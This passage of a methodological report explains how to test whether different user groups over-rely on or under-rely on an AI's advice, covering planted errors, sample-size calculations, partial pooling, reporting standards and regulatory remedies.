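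The evaluator then chooses groups and writes down why they might rely on the AI differently. The label "older people" doesn't explain a difference, so it would be better to name a suspected cause, such as weaker working memory, and measure it. That measure may predict errors better than age does.

An evaluator should compare each group's results with two benchmarks: how often its members are right without the AI, and how often the AI is right for them. To measure the first, the evaluator can ask participants to answer before they see each piece of advice, or in a separate session without AI. To test whether skill predicts benefit, the evaluator should measure skill and benefit on different cases, so that luck does not create a false link between them. The evaluator should measure the AI's accuracy on each group's own questions, speech or photographs. Simulated users can help with a trial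 run, but they may misrepresent the group.

Planting errors in the AI's advice lets the evaluator know which advice is wrong. The questions that get wrong advice should be chosen at random. Otherwise they could be harder than the rest, as they may have been in the mammogram experiment. The errors should include both false alarms and missed problems, because people may catch one kind and not the other. The test also needs correct advice to measure under-reliance.

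Evaluators have to balance a realistic error rate against the length of the test. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a participant has to answer 120 questions to see six errors. To show six errors in only 20 questions, an evaluator would have to make 30% of the advice wrong, and participants who noticed might become more suspicious than ordinary users. The evaluator can check for this by giving some participants a lower error rate and comparing how participants at each rate respond to the first error they see.

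Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator should decide which comparison is the main one, how large a gap would matter, and what the developer will do if a gap that large appears. If the plan includes a trust questionnaire, the evaluator should check that the questions measure trust in the same way in each group.

### How many people each group needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a gap between two groups that follow 30% and 40% of wrong advice. For the usual 80% chance of finding the gap at the 5% significance level, the number of independent answers the study needs from each group is

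n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. This gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 353 answers per group.

If over-reliance means abandoning a correct first answer, the evaluator can measure it only on questions the person first got right. To get six usable answers per person, the test needs about ten planted errors for a group whose first answers are right 60% of the time and about seven for one that is right 90% of the time.

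Six answers from one person also tell an evaluator less than one answer from each of six people, because some people follow nearly all wrong advice and others almost none. The within-person correlation, ρ, describes this tendency. It is 0 if one person's answers are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person always does the same thing. With m answers per person,

people per group = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

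With six answers per person and a correlation of 0.3, the study needs 353 × 2.5 ÷ 6, or about 147 people per group. The table shows how this number changes with the size of the gap and the number of answers.

| Usable answers per person | People per group to detect 30% against 40% | People per group to detect 30% against 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 1,372 |
| 3 | 188 | 732 |
| 6 | 147 | 572 |
| 12 | 126 | 492 |
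| 24 | 116 | 452 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires nearly four times as many people. Asking each person more questions helps much less than adding people. For the 10-point gap, each group would need at least about 106 people (353 × 0.3), however many questions each person answered. The questions should also vary between people, because if everyone sees the same six planted errors, the result may depend on those six.

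The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a small pilot study can provide a better figure. The true value could be higher, judging by Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions. The variance in how often people declined to answer their six questions was about four times what chance alone would produce, which implies a correlation of about 0.6 (from 1 + 5ρ = 4). If people were equally consistent in following wrong advice, the evaluation would need about 235 people per group instead of 147.

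Under the original assumptions, a study with the FDA's minimum of 15 people per group could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 31 percentage points, so it could miss a gap as large as the one between the least and most experienced readers of mammograms, which was about 26 points.

Specialists may be too scarce to recruit two equal groups. An evaluator who can find only 100 specialists, rather than 147, could compensate by recruiting about 277 people for the other group. With only 80 specialists, the other group would need about 900 people, and with fewer than about 74, the other group could never be large enough.

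### Whether a safeguard helps both groups equally

It takes far more people to find out whether a safeguard helps two groups equally than to find out whether it helps on average. Suppose N people take part, and half of them see a warning about AI errors. If σ² is the variance of people's scores, the variance of the warning's estimated effect is

σ² ÷ (N/2) + σ² ÷ (N/2) = 4σ² ÷ N

Now suppose that half of the participants are professionals and half are members of the public. The effect in each group comes from only N/2 people, so its variance is 8σ² ÷ N. Subtracting one effect from the other adds their variances:

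8σ² ÷ N + 8σ² ÷ N = 16σ² ÷ N

The estimated difference between groups has four times the variance of the estimated average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. Detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many, because halving any effect quadruples the required sample.

A study needs 294 people, half with the warning and half without, to detect a fall in over-reliance from 40% to 30%. If the warning lowers over-reliance by 15 points in one group and 5 in the other, the average reduction is still 10 points, but detecting the difference between the groups requires 1,176 people. If the reductions are 12.5 and 7.5 points, the study needs 4,704 people. The cognitive-forcing experiment with photographs of meals had 199 participants.

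A hospital may only need to know whether doctors and nurses each follow less than 20% of wrong advice when a warning is on, rather than whether the warning helps both groups equally. If a group's true rate is 10%, testing about 35 people with six answers each would give an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 20%, using a one-sided 5% test. This would not show that the warning caused the low rate.

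### Unplanned comparisons and very small groups

An evaluator who finds no gap between the planned groups may be tempted to compare others, such as men and women or frequent and occasional users. With eight such comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 34% (1 − 0.95⁸) if the tests are independent and the groups do not differ.

To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, the evaluator could require each of the eight tests to reach a significance level of 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006. But this would raise the sample needed to detect the 10-point gap from 147 to about 240 people per group. Planning only one or two comparisons would require fewer people. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to choose in advance how they will handle multiple tests.

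Small groups also produce extreme results by chance. Partial pooling reduces this problem by moving each group's estimate towards the overall average, with a larger adjustment for groups that provide less data:

pooled rate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + chance variance in the group's rate)

Suppose that people follow 30% of wrong advice on average, and that the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. One group of 15 people, with six answers each, has an observed rate of 50%. In a group this small, chance alone gives the observed rate a standard deviation of about 7.6 points. The weight on the group's own rate, w, is therefore 5² ÷ (5² + 7.6²), or 0.30, and the pooled rate is 36%. If the group had 150 people, w would be 0.81 and the pooled rate 46%. Yu and colleagues made a similar adjustment when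 they estimated how much each radiologist gained from AI.

Partial pooling can also hide a real problem. If an AI often misunderstands one dialect, speakers of that dialect may follow 50% of wrong advice, and combining them with everyone else would make the problem look smaller. The evaluator should therefore publish the group's own rate beside the pooled one, and recruit more people from any group they have specific reason to think differs. Two or three groups are also too few to estimate how much groups vary, so the size of the adjustment is largely a guess.

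### When a small targeted study is better

A large representative sample can contain very few of the people an evaluator cares about. Suppose 2,000 adults each answer six questions after receiving wrong advice, and follow it 30% of the time on average. If the within-person correlation is 0.3, the margin of error for that average is only about 1.3 points. But if 1% of the participants are nurses, the nurses' rate is estimated from 20 people and has a margin of error of about 13 points. A study of 60 nurses would reduce that margin to about 7.5 points.

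The targeted study is the better choice for a product that nurses will use to make important decisions, especially if their skills differ from the public's. For a general chatbot, the representative sample may be more useful, because it shows how often wrong advice will mislead people across the whole population. It is also better for finding small effects that are similar for everyone.

A targeted sample can still be too narrow. Sixty nurses from one teaching hospital share the same training and procedures, so their results may not hold elsewhere. Recruiting ten nurses from each of six hospitals would usually give a better picture of the profession.

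### What to report and what to change

Readers should be able to recalculate the main results for each group. They need to know how the evaluator recruited people, how often those people were right without the AI, and how often the AI's advice to them was right. They also need the counts behind each percentage, broken down by whether the person's first answer and the AI's advice were right. Kahn and colleagues' published totals from West Point lacked this breakdown, so readers can't compare under-reliance between cadets and the public.

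The evaluator should also describe the planted errors, the interface and the version of the AI, because a later version may make different mistakes. To judge the risk of false alarms, readers need to know every comparison the evaluator made and which ones were in the original plan. If a study finds no significant gap, it should give the range of gaps consistent with the data, such as "between 4 points lower and 12 points higher", rather than just report "no difference".

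A gap in reliance between groups does not always need fixing, so the evaluator should first check whether either group would get better results by relying on the AI more or less. If so, the remedy depends on the cause.

If the AI gives one group worse advice, or advice that is harder for them to check, the best response is to change the product. A developer could improve how the AI handles a dialect, or show blind users where several descriptions of a photograph disagree. The FDA generally prefers such changes to written warnings and training, because users may not have the instructions with them and may forget what they learned. Similarly, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and provide information and, where appropriate, training.

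Training may be the best remedy if one group lacks the skill to recognise errors, as the early-stage radiology residents seemed to. A company should test whether its training provides that skill. If people make errors on critical tasks in the final test, the FDA does not accept a plan for more training unless new data show that the training would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

If neither remedy closes the gap, the company should narrow its claim about who can use the product safely. Evidence from experienced radiologists would support a claim about them, but not about residents. Similarly, the FDA advises that if a device does not accommodate people with certain functional limitations, its label should explain what abilities a user needs.

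A narrower claim works best when an organisation controls who uses the product. A hospital can keep residents from using a tool unsupervised, but a label will not stop people from opening a public chatbot. If the chatbot misleads one group more often, its developer has to improve it for that group or accept that those users will stay at greater risk.
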